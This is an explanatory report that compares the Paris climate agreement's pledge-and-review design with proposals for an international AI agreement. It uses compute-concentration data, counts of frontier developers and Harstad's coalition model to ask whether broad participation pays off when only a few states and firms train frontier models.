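# Universal pledge-and-review agreements when few states can train frontier AI

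## What is pledge-and-review, and what problem was it built to solve?

Pledge-and-review is a way of making an international agreement in which each party sets its own commitment and all the parties review the commitments together at regular intervals. Governments used it for the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which nearly every state submits a plan for limiting its greenhouse gas emissions. Some writers have since proposed it for artificial intelligence, particularly for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. But every country emits greenhouse gases, while only a small number of firms in very few states train frontier models. What would near-universal membership achieve, what would its drawbacks be, and could a single developer that refused restraint cancel the restraint of the rest?

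### The Paris procedure, step by step

The procedure runs in a five-year cycle. Article 4 of the *Paris Agreement*, adopted under the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), requires every party to write its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and to submit a new one every five years. The secretariat records each NDC in a public registry, and no other party has to approve the content. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2020), an economic analysis of the climate treaties, lists some of the first pledges: the European Union offered to cut emissions by 40 per cent, Canada by 30 per cent and the United States by 26 to 28 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable because each government also chose its own baseline. The European Union measured its cut from 1990 emissions, while Canada and the United States measured theirs from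 2005.

Each party then submits a report every two years, with an inventory of its emissions and the information others need to track its progress towards its NDC. Technical experts examine the report and point out where the party could improve, and then the other parties hold their own review. Developing countries that lack the capacity to report in full may claim some flexibility, but they must name the constraint and estimate when they will overcome it.

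Every five years, beginning in 2023, the parties also carry out a "global stocktake" to assess whether their combined efforts are on course to meet the treaty's goals. The main goals are to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. If the parties are falling short, they do not assign each country a share of the shortfall. Each government decides for itself what the result means for its next NDC.

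### What is binding and what is not

The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but only some of its provisions create legal duties. Bodansky's *Paris Agreement* (2021) explains that a party must prepare, communicate and maintain successive nationally determined contributions (NDCs), provide the information needed to understand them, account for them, and pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving them, but it has no obligation to achieve them. A state that pledges a 30 per cent cut in emissions, adopts policies that could plausibly deliver it, reports honestly and achieves only 20 per cent has not breached the treaty, but a state that never submits an NDC has.

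Bodansky treats the rule that each new NDC should go further than the last as an expectation and does not list it among the legal obligations. Article 15 sets up an expert compliance committee but requires it to work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" manner, so there is little to enforce the rule with, and the pressure on states that fall behind comes from publicity.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, answering questions from the UN General Assembly, read the duties somewhat more strictly. The judges held that preparing an NDC is not enough and that its content matters, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), they also held that parties must act with due diligence and that successive NDCs must together be capable of achieving the temperature goal. The opinion was unanimous, but it is advisory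 and does not oblige states to meet their targets. In the text that the United Nations circulated, the judges describe the parallel duty in customary law, to prevent significant environmental harm, as a duty of conduct. A state must use all the means reasonably available to it but is not obliged to succeed.

### Why Paris replaced Kyoto

Before pledge-and-review, governments tried a stricter method. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, they negotiated legally binding emission targets with one another. According to UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol*, the targets covered 37 industrialized countries and economies in transition and the European Union, and added up to an average cut of 5 per cent from 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. A compliance system with an enforcement branch backed the targets. Developing countries, including China, took on no new targets.

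Negotiating the Kyoto Protocol led some governments to promise more than they would have offered alone. Harstad cites the legal scholars Bodansky and Rajamani, who found that mutual concessions led the United States to accept a cut of 7 per cent, a much stronger target than it had wanted. But the United States never ratified the protocol. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025), which compares the climate conferences with the recent series of AI summits, attributes the domestic backlash to China's exemption. American politicians saw that a cap at home would hurt their economy while China remained free to burn coal. Perlo judges that the American absence essentially defeated the protocol's aim of capping emissions.

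The second round went worse. Seven countries that had signed the protocol declared they would not contribute to a second commitment period. The remaining parties adopted new targets for 2013 to 2020 at Doha in December 2012, but the amendment setting those targets needed 144 acceptances to take effect. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

Meanwhile, governments were looking for an agreement that would cover a larger share of global emissions. The 2009 Copenhagen conference produced the Copenhagen Accord, a political agreement without the force of a treaty. States set their own pledges under it, so the bottom-up method was in use six years before Paris. The accord lacked detailed rules on accounting and transparency, and some governments wrote pledges so vague that, according to Bodansky, other parties could not understand them.

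The Paris negotiators kept the self-set pledge and built a treaty around it. In 2013 they replaced the word "commitments" with "contributions", which left open whether the pledges would be binding. In 2014 they specified what information a pledge should contain. By the opening of the Paris conference in late 2015, more than 180 states had submitted one. Harstad, whose model reproduces the change of method, attributes it partly to growth in the number of countries whose emissions matter. Bodansky credits the mixed design with the treaty's virtually universal acceptance. He adds that the first round of NDCs did not put the world on a path to either temperature goal, which the parties acknowledged in the decision adopting the treaty.

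### Who had to join, and who belongs now

Under Article 21, the Paris Agreement could enter into force only after at least 55 parties to its parent convention, together accounting for at least 55 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions, had ratified it. These thresholds prevented the agreement from taking effect with only minor emitters or only a handful of large ones. It entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than a year after its adoption.

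UNFCCC's *The Paris Agreement* lists 194 parties as of 27 January 2026, the day the second American withdrawal took effect. A party may give notice of withdrawal once it has been bound by the agreement for three years, and it leaves a year later. The United States first withdrew under the first Trump administration and rejoined on 19 February 2021, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, which ranks it as the second largest emitter today and the largest in history. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the only other countries outside the agreement are Iran, Libya and Yemen.

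The Paris Agreement needed at least 55 parties producing at least 55 percent of global emissions only to enter into force, so it remains in force without the United States. This US exit may last longer than the previous one, because President Trump announced on 7 January 2026 that the country would also leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Article 20 opens the Paris Agreement only to parties to that convention, so a later administration would have to rejoin both.

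### Public goods, free riders, participation and depth

Four terms from economics and political science describe the problem the negotiators faced. A *public good* is something that benefits everyone once it exists, whether or not they helped to provide it. A stable climate is the standard example, because a tonne of carbon dioxide that Norway does not emit reduces warming in Bangladesh as much as in Norway.

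A *free rider* enjoys such a good without sharing its cost. A country that keeps its coal plants running while its neighbours pay to close theirs still gets a milder climate. Harstad's model shows how large the resulting shortfall can be. In the model, each tonne of avoided emissions is worth an amount *a* to each of *n* identical countries. A country that considers only itself cuts emissions until one more tonne costs *a*, but the group does best if each country cuts until one more tonne costs *n* times *a*. If, for example, there were a hundred countries and each gained one dollar per tonne, every country would stop when the next tonne cost more than a dollar, even though that tonne would be worth a hundred dollars to the group.

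*Participation* is the number of parties that join an agreement. Kyoto set targets for 37 countries and the European Union, while Paris has pledges from nearly every country.

*Depth* is how far an agreement makes its parties go beyond what they would have done anyway. If a country's emissions would have fallen by 25 per cent because gas and solar power had become cheaper than coal, a pledge to cut them by 30 per cent has a depth of five percentage points. Depth is much harder to measure than participation, since nobody can observe what a government would have done without the agreement.

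Broad participation and deep commitments can conflict. Bodansky's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* gives legal form as an example. Binding status may signal greater commitment, but it works against the treaty if it leads states to stay out or promise less. Economists describe this as a choice between narrow-but-deep and broad-but-shallow agreements. Kyoto was closer to narrow and deep, while Paris is broad and, at least in its first round of pledges, shallow.

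### Who trains a frontier model

An AI agreement would have to restrain the training of frontier models, which is a different kind of thing from a country's emissions. A frontier model begins as a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers run huge quantities of text, code and images through it on thousands of specialized chips, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts the material better. This can take months. Further training then makes the model better at following instructions and solving problems. Specialists measure the total computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that the chips perform. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty meant to stop developers from building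 AI far beyond human ability, therefore sets its limits on training in FLOP and would have inspectors check them by keeping track of the chips.

Firms train frontier AI because they have the money, chips, data centres and engineers. A government can regulate or forbid a training run on its territory, but it generally does not own the machines or employ the people who run them. Emissions are similar up to a point, since power companies, factories and drivers produce most of them and the state makes a pledge that covers them all. But there are few enough AI developers that they can sign pledges themselves.

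Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), dated 9 November 2026. The developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down model operations within their control, including during training. Four of the companies, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI, are American, but neither the US nor the Chinese government signed. The declaration's only connection to the Paris Agreement on climate change is the city, and it contains no cycle of individual pledges and reviews. Only states and regional organizations of states can be parties to the Paris Agreement. Under the same rule, none of the nine companies could have signed the declaration.

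### The proposals for an "AI Paris Agreement"

The main argument for copying the Paris Agreement is that more states would take part. *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, a Harvard International Review essay updated in February 2025, argues that the Kyoto Protocol's collectively negotiated targets probably discouraged some large polluters from taking part, while the greater autonomy allowed under Paris probably brought more countries in. The essay warns that AI could repeat Kyoto's problem, because the states that contribute most to the risk may not join the binding convention on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024.

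The same essay says the Paris Agreement did not stop states from promising little and free-riding, and that states hesitate to criticize others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. According to the essay, China and the United States probably have less political will to regulate themselves on AI than on climate. It also reports that most experts who compare the two fields recommend a scientific monitoring body, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, rather than a treaty. The remaining argument for a wide agreement is that it would show diplomacy between rivals is still possible, which is a largely symbolic benefit.

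Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, makes a more demanding proposal in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, a 2026 essay in Pearls and Irritations. She values the Paris Agreement because parties can keep updating it and because it combines voluntary commitments, mutual pressure and broad participation. She thinks an AI agreement would be legitimate only if developing economies and middle powers had a voice alongside the countries at the frontier. But she would add independent testing of dangerous systems, protection of model weights (the trained parameters), and political bodies able to impose consequences on those who ignore their commitments. She takes these features from nuclear control because trust between the United States and China is weak and software spreads easily. Her agreement would therefore keep the Paris Agreement's cycle and membership but drop its non-punitive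 rule, which may have helped secure that membership.

Pledge-and-review has already had one small test in AI, on the technology's environmental footprint rather than its dangers. On 16 November 2026, the hosts of the UN climate conference in Antalya and the UN's digital agency launched the Antalya AI Pledge. It is voluntary and creates no new obligations, and its endorsers are to take stock at each climate conference until 2030, according to The Rio Times's *Antalya Climate Summit Launches AI Pledge* (2026). Even on these light terms, only 11 governments had joined when the conference ended, and neither the United States nor China was among them, according to Discover Magazine's *A Global Pledge to Combat the Environmental Impact of AI* (2026). The list stays open until the next conference, so more may join.

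Perlo accepts much of the comparison with climate diplomacy. He wants governments to start work on binding AI agreements soon because it took 21 annual conferences to reach the Paris Agreement. But he sees no direct parallel in climate policy to the concentration of advanced computing power in a few nations, primarily the United States and China. India, Russia and Brazil matter to the climate because of their emissions, and he thinks they are unlikely ever to matter to AI development in the same way. If negotiators copied Article 21 and replaced emissions with computing power, meeting the required share would depend on the same two countries, and most of the 55 ratifications would come from states with no frontier developer to regulate.

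## How few states and firms can train frontier AI models?

Frontier AI requires engineers, data and computing power, and computing power is the easiest of these to count. AI chips are expensive physical goods made in very few factories, so outsiders can track them through purchases and customs records. In every count, the United States is far ahead and China is second, but the size of the gap varies.

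### Where the chips are

In 2025 a common estimate put the United States at 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China at 15 per cent and the European Union at 5 per cent. The figures came from Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI. Its researchers listed more than 500 clusters, which are large groups of AI chips wired together, and added up their performance by country. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) used these shares in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* to argue that mid-sized economies should build a frontier model together.

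Pilz and Rahman estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity in March 2025, though they thought the overall distribution was broadly right. A rough check also suggests that coverage was low. Abecassis and colleagues chart about 1.4 million "H100-equivalents" (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip) in the United States, China and the other G7 countries together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million, about twelve times as much.

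Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China publishes little about its infrastructure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also acknowledges that a cluster's location does not show who uses it, because customers abroad can rent the machines. Epoch AI has since retired the dataset.

In October 2026 Epoch published a different kind of estimate, built mainly from customs records. The method works because almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, one of the last steps in making them (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the computing capacity supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. China has a larger share of the chips, about 18 per cent, but many of them are weaker models. The American share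 of new capacity has grown from 60 to 63 per cent a year in 2022 to 2024 to about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that uses Epoch's data.

Counts based on customs records may miss smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the customs-based figure missed all of these chips, China's share would be closer to 15 per cent than 10, in line with the older estimate, and the American lead would be about five to one.

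### The effective number of states

The *effective number* of parties makes it possible to compare how concentrated AI and emissions are. Economists calculate it by squaring each party's share, adding up the squares and dividing one by the total. If two states each held half of something, the squares would add up to 0.5 and the effective number would be 2. If one state held nearly everything, the number would be close to 1, however many others held small amounts.

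For the 2025 shares, the squares of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.05 add up to 0.5875, which gives an effective number of 1.7. The remaining 5 per cent hardly changes it. Epoch's newer shares give 1.8 or 1.9, depending on how the other countries divide their 18 per cent.

Emissions are concentrated too. Payne (2011), in *Scaling down climate action*, cites a count in which the top dozen emitters, with the European Union as one, produce 74 per cent of emissions from fossil fuels. Calculating the effective number of emitters requires assumptions about how the twelve divide that total. Suppose that China emits 30 per cent, the United States 11, India 8, the European Union 6 and Russia 5, which are round figures close to recent shares, and that seven more emitters produce 2 per cent each, which brings the total to 74 per cent. If the remaining 26 per cent is spread thinly over everyone else, the effective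 number is about 8.5.

| | United States | China | All others | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 1.7 |
| AI capacity supplied, 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | 10% | 18% | 1.8–1.9 |
| AI capacity supplied, first half of 2026 (assuming 10% for China) | 78% | 10% | 12% | 1.6 |
| Emissions (round figures) | 11% | 30% | 59% | 8.5 |

Emissions and frontier training differ mainly in how much happens outside the leading group. China and the United States produce well under half of the world's emissions, but by the writer Dror Poleg's tally they now account for nearly all the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database. Other countries can still hold 18 per cent of capacity because most AI chips are not used for frontier training. Epoch estimates that most of the world's AI computing probably does not go to frontier developers.

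The effective number is a limited guide to diplomacy because it measures the size of a party's share and ignores what the party can do with it. China has perhaps a tenth of the world's capacity, yet its developers produce models that are only months behind the best. China therefore counts as a full party for an agreement on training, so two is a better figure than 1.7.

### Counting the developers

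In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield wrote that international governance could focus on "5-10 of the biggest companies in the world". *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), a prize essay by the student Charlie Andrade, describes the frontier as "perhaps two dozen organizations" in the United States and China.

The two numbers measure different things. Belfield asks who can pay for the largest training runs, now and in the future. He expected that by 2030 a single run might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, five gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. Only the largest technology companies, and the developers partnered with them, could raise that much. Andrade asks which organizations hold the chips, computing power and model weights at the frontier today. He names nine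 and doesn't list the rest, so his figure is a rough indication of scale.

In late 2026, the five firms at the front are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX, all of them American. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an index in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47. It reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta are also ahead of every Chinese developer. SpaceX also counts because it makes the Grok models and owns Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch describes as the world's largest AI data centre.

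Andrade lists six Chinese companies: Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* adds Tencent, bringing the total for both countries to twelve. Getting much closer to two dozen requires including companies that matter mainly because they own or make computing hardware. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Three of those are not among the twelve. Adding them and Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, brings the count to sixteen, and the rest would have to be smaller laboratories.

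Belfield's range therefore falls between a strict count of five and a looser count of twelve. Data centre owners also matter for an agreement on training, because a developer that rents its chips can train only if an owner supplies them.

### How long will the concentration last?

A developer that falls far enough behind stops being a relevant party. The usual measure is its lag, the time by which it trails the leaders. 80,000 Hours estimates the Chinese lag at six and a half months, because across dozens of tests the best Chinese models now score about as well as American models did that long ago. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch estimates a gap of six to seven months between Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also reports a September estimate by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Anyone can download the trained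 parameters of an open-weight model, and most leading Chinese developers publish theirs.

Stanford's researchers went further in April 2026, judging that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 per cent ahead (Yeh, 2026, *Taiwan critical to AI hardware resilience*). According to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), that figure comes from Arena, a ranking by human preference in which the leading models had 1,503 and 1,464 points. It is less informative than the estimates in months, because people may like two models' answers almost equally even when one is much better at difficult work. For example, Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3, released in July, was comparable to the best American models, and Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), called it likely the most capable Chinese model.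 But Heffernan writes that a joint assessment by the American and British governments found it significantly weaker than the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

Followers keep up partly through *distillation*, the training of one model on another model's outputs. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains that developers at the frontier have no better model to learn from, so they rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from its successes. American firms now devote more than half of their computing resources to such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can collect the finished answers and train on those instead. In one study, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model.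 Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in that story, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation. The independent estimates are also less certain than they look. According to Heffernan's summary, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and concluded that distillation recovers about half of that. But other kinds of help would also shorten the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* prefers the term "drafting", as in cycling in another rider's slipstream, and includes efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven, published research, purchased training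 material and espionage. It estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) similarly separates China's homegrown capabilities from those derived from the United States.

If these estimates are roughly right, the current lag depends on American decisions. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent and could cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, though it does not promise they will last. The US Department of Commerce has also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese customers through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reports that the two measures together could lengthen the lag to nine months.

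Rising costs also favour the leaders. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. A developer has to pay for training before it can sell the model, and the followers have less income to cover that cost. Epoch finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

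China's chip industry seems unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. The memory shortage may ease, however. The Chinese memory maker CXMT raised $8.6 billion by listing its shares and will spend the money on production, according to Kim in *Taiwan’s share of Korean chip exports more than doubles*.

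Better training methods counteract the concentration. In early 2025, DeepSeek claimed to have spent just $6 million training a model that rivalled the best American ones, when American companies were spending tens of millions. Stanford's researchers cite OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to more careful selection of training data. Such gains make it cheaper to reach a given level of performance, but the leaders can apply the same methods on much larger clusters, so the gains help a follower stay close more than they help it take the lead.

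A third frontier power would most likely be a group of states that pool their resources. Abecassis and colleagues argue that European and other mid-sized economies could together produce frontier models within a few years, citing five planned European "Gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each and EU commitments of at least €20 billion. They project that this sum would buy roughly one leading cluster in 2028, and they concede that keeping up would probably take significantly more money. The plan could feasibly place these economies among the states behind the leaders, but nobody has yet committed the money to keep them at the frontier.

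Forecasts of capacity show the same slow change. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, Europe 5 per cent and everyone else outside the United States 11 per cent. That leaves 69 per cent for the United States and gives an effective number of about 2.0, still less than a quarter of the figure for emissions.

### Three groups of states

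Only the United States and China train frontier models today. France comes closest among other states, because the French company Mistral has built models that perform somewhat below the frontier at lower cost.

*States that supply chips or host data centres.* Taiwan is the most important because its company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix make the high-bandwidth memory for these chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Belfield notes that many steps in this supply chain have one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled nuclear-related good has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

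Countries that host data centres have less control. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* names Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as countries that based their AI ambitions on access to computing power. They need foreign chips to fill their data centres, so Washington can restrict how they use the chips. But data centres in Asia affected who could train models by renting capacity to Chinese developers.

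If the second group has about a dozen members, roughly 180 states remain. They may buy AI models, download open-weight ones and be harmed by an accident, but none of their decisions about training would change what happens at the frontier.

### How many relevant parties?

Two states, the United States and China, are at the frontier today, with between five and twelve relevant developers. The lower figure counts only the leading American firms, and the higher one adds the seven Chinese firms. Twelve is the better basis for an agreement because the Chinese firms are only about half a year behind, so their decisions would matter if the leaders held back. An agreement that also controlled the supply of chips would need Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, for a total of five states.

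The range for about 2030 is wider, at two to four frontier states and five to fifteen developers. The low end assumes that training costs rise as projected and defences against distillation hold, which would force most Chinese firms to merge their efforts or fall behind. The high end assumes that a pooled European project succeeds, one of the data-centre hosts starts training its own models, and efficiency gains let a few more firms keep pace. Even four states would equal only about 2 per cent of the number of parties to the Paris Agreement, which has 194.

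These ranges depend on Belfield's explicit assumption that more computing power will keep producing better models. He lists developments that would undermine it, including a breakdown of that relationship, a large improvement in algorithms, and methods for spreading one training run across many distant sites. If any of these happened, counting chips would no longer show who could train a frontier model, and the number of relevant parties could grow well beyond fifteen.

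## Does breadth pay when only a few parties matter?

Under pledge-and-review, governments accept weaker commitments so that more of them will join. This tradeoff can be worthwhile when many parties matter, because many small contributions may add up to more than a few big ones. It is less clearly worthwhile when two states and about a dozen developers do all the frontier training. Economists have studied the tradeoff since the 1990s, mostly for climate treaties, and Harstad's model can be used to calculate how many relevant parties there must be for broader participation to justify weaker commitments.

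### Narrow and deep, or broad and shallow

In early economic models of climate treaties, Hoel, Carraro and Siniscalco, and Barrett treated a treaty as a coalition that any state may join or leave. According to Jakob, Lessmann and Wildgrube (2014), these models show that a global agreement can sustain only a few participants or small gains, because states have a strong incentive to free-ride.

Part of the pessimism comes from the standard models' assumption that members choose the targets that maximize their joint welfare (Finus 2004, *Modesty pays*). Such targets are ambitious and expensive, and a state can avoid the expense by staying out. In *Modesty May Pay!*, Finus and Maus (2008) let members choose modest targets instead. Membership then costs less, more states join, and the treaty can achieve more in total, although it cannot reach the best possible outcome.

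Schmalensee (1996), in *Greenhouse Policy Architectures and Institutions*, described a "broad, then deep" strategy, in which many nations first join a cheap agreement and raise its ambition later. Climate diplomacy moved in the opposite direction, from Kyoto to Paris, and Harstad built his model partly to explain why.

### How the model works

Harstad's model, published in the *Economic Journal* in 2023, depends on one number, *w*, the weight that a party gives to other members' gains when it sets its own commitment. If *w* is 1, a government values a dollar of benefit to another member as much as a dollar of its own. Harstad uses this value to approximate the Kyoto talks, where governments made their concessions conditional on one another's. If *w* is 0, a government ignores the other members and does only what it would have done without a treaty. Under pledge-and-review, *w* is above 0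 but well below 1, because each government writes its own pledge.

In an earlier paper, from 2018, Harstad explains why *w* would be above zero. All parties announce their pledges at the same time, and any party may then reject the whole set, which delays the agreement. If everyone knew exactly how much delay the others would tolerate, each party could lower its pledge slightly without provoking a rejection, and pledges would fall to what each party would have done anyway. But governments do not know this, so a very low pledge risks rejection. Under fairly general conditions, this uncertainty makes *w* positive but below one half, and close to zero when there is little uncertainty.

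The effect of *w* is easiest to see in simplified units. Suppose that each unit of effort a member makes beyond what it would do alone is worth 1 to each of the other members. Also suppose that *x* units of this extra effort cost that member *x*²/2, so each unit costs more than the last. Harstad's version also includes investment in technology and discounts the future, but those terms cancel out of the comparisons below.

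In an agreement with *n* members, each unit one member contributes gives the others a total benefit of *n* − 1. The member values this benefit at *w*(*n* − 1) and adds effort until the burden of the next unit equals that value, so it contributes *w*(*n* − 1) units. With five members and *w* = 1, each contributes 4 units, receives 16 from the others and bears a burden of 8, for a net gain of 8. With *w* = 0.25, each contributes 1 unit, receives 4 and bears a burden of 0.5, for a net gain of 3.5.

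So when membership is fixed, a lower *w* leaves everyone worse off. The economists Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole had this kind of weakness in mind when they called pledge-and-review "completely inadequate" in 2015.

The result changes if parties may choose whether to join. A member that leaves gains *w*²(*n* − 1)²/2 by no longer contributing. But it loses *w*(*n* − 1), because each of the other members has one fewer partner to consider and reduces its own contribution by *w*. Staying is worthwhile as long as *n* − 1 is at most 2/*w*, so the largest stable coalition has 1 + 2/*w* members, rounded down.

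With *w* = 1 the formula gives three members, the standard result of the older models. In a group of four, each member would lose 4.5 by staying and only 3 by leaving, so one would leave. With *w* = 0.25 the coalition can hold nine members, and with *w* = 1/97 it can hold 195. Harstad got 1/97 by working backwards from the Paris Agreement to find the weight at which about 195 countries would want to join.

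Each member contributes 2 units in all of these coalitions, because the lower weight and the larger number of partners cancel out. Three members under Kyoto-style bargaining therefore contribute 6 units between them, and 195 members under pledge-and-review contribute 390. This result assumes that costs rise with the square of effort. Harstad reports that if costs rise more steeply, each member of the larger coalition does less than a member of the smaller one but still gains more. The broad agreement is still very shallow. If all 195 countries gave full weight to one another, each would contribute 194 units instead of 2.

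### How many parties breadth needs

The larger coalition can form only if there are enough parties to join it. In a summary of the research for Harvard's Belfer Center, Harstad calls larger membership the main benefit of pledge-and-review and finds the procedure especially attractive when there are many potential participants. In his lecture slides *International Climate Action*, Harstad (2023) lists having relatively few countries as one of the situations in which governments face a real choice between breadth and depth.

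His condition for preferring pledge-and-review can be written as follows:

min(*N* − 1, 2/*w*) ÷ max(*C* − 1, 2/*v*) > √[ *v*(1 − *v*/2) ÷ *w*(1 − *w*/2) ]

Here *N* is the number of relevant parties, *C* is the number that will join under either procedure, *w* is the weight under pledge-and-review and *v* is the weight under Kyoto-style bargaining. The left side shows how much larger the pledge-and-review coalition is, and that coalition's size cannot exceed the lower of *N* and the stable maximum. The right side shows how much depth the members give up. Breadth benefits the members when the gain in size is greater than the loss of depth.

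Harstad gives an example with 195 potential parties, *w* = 1/97 and *v* = 1. The right side is then 6.98, and the parties prefer pledge-and-review only if 28 or fewer of them would have joined a Kyoto-style treaty. Kyoto had 37 countries with targets, so he thinks the strict method made sense in the 1990s.

For AI, it is more useful to fix a low number of committed parties and ask how many relevant parties there must be for pledge-and-review to do better. Suppose that at most three are committed in advance, so the Kyoto-style coalition has three members, each with a net gain of 2. Under pledge-and-review with *w* = 1/97, each member's net gain is about 0.0103 times (*n* − 1)², which is 1.73 with 14 members and 2.01 with 15. Pledge-and-review therefore gives each member a larger net gain when there are at least 15 parties, though the advantage at 15 is slight.

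The table shows that the result is sensitive to *w*. Its last column uses a different criterion, the members' total effort, which is 6 units in the Kyoto-style coalition of three.

| Weight under pledge-and-review (*w*) | Largest stable coalition | Relevant parties needed for members to gain more | Relevant parties needed for total effort to be higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/97 | 195 | 15 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 6 | 9 |
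| 0.25 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The two tests differ because members care about the burden of contributing as well as the benefits. With 15 parties and *w* = 1/97, each member contributes about 0.14 units and the total is about 2.2, little more than a third of what three members would contribute under the strict method. The members are still slightly better off, because their own burden is almost zero. The outsiders are much worse off, because they had benefited from the three members' efforts without contributing. Harstad argues that in climate agreements, too, the committed countries tend to switch to pledge-and-review too soon for the good of the world as a whole. The last column is the relevant one for anyone who wants an AI agreement for the restraint it produces.

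### Which numbers suit AI?

With two frontier states, pledge-and-review never beats a Kyoto-style agreement, whatever the value of *w*. In this model, a Kyoto-style agreement can hold three members, so the United States and China would both join. Pledge-and-review therefore can't add members and only weakens the commitments. The same is true with three frontier states.

With five states (the total if the three main chip suppliers join), whether members gain more under pledge-and-review than under the strict method depends on *w*. They gain more when *w* is 0.25 (3.5 against 2) but less when it is 0.1 (1.5 against 2). Even when *w* is 0.25, their total effort under pledge-and-review is 5 units, compared with 6 for three states under the strict method.

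Breadth looks better if the parties are the twelve or so relevant developers. At 0.1, all twelve would join and contribute about 13 units, more than twice the effort of a strict coalition of three. At 0.25, only nine would join, but they would contribute 18 units. At 1/97, even twelve parties are too few. But all twelve developers work in the United States or China, whose governments can bind them, so twelve is the right number only if the firms make their own pledges. If the two governments negotiate instead, most of the free-rider problem that breadth was meant to solve disappears.

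Nobody has estimated *w* for AI, and the Paris value is a poor guide. Harstad derived 1/97 from the fact that nearly every country joined. If only five parties matter, any weight up to 0.5 would persuade all five to join, so full membership would reveal very little about *w*. There is also reason to expect a higher weight among a few parties. If China found an American pledge too weak, it could block the deal, whereas hardly any single government could have blocked the Paris Agreement. A range of 0.1 to 0.5 therefore seems more plausible for AI than 1/97, though this is a judgement.

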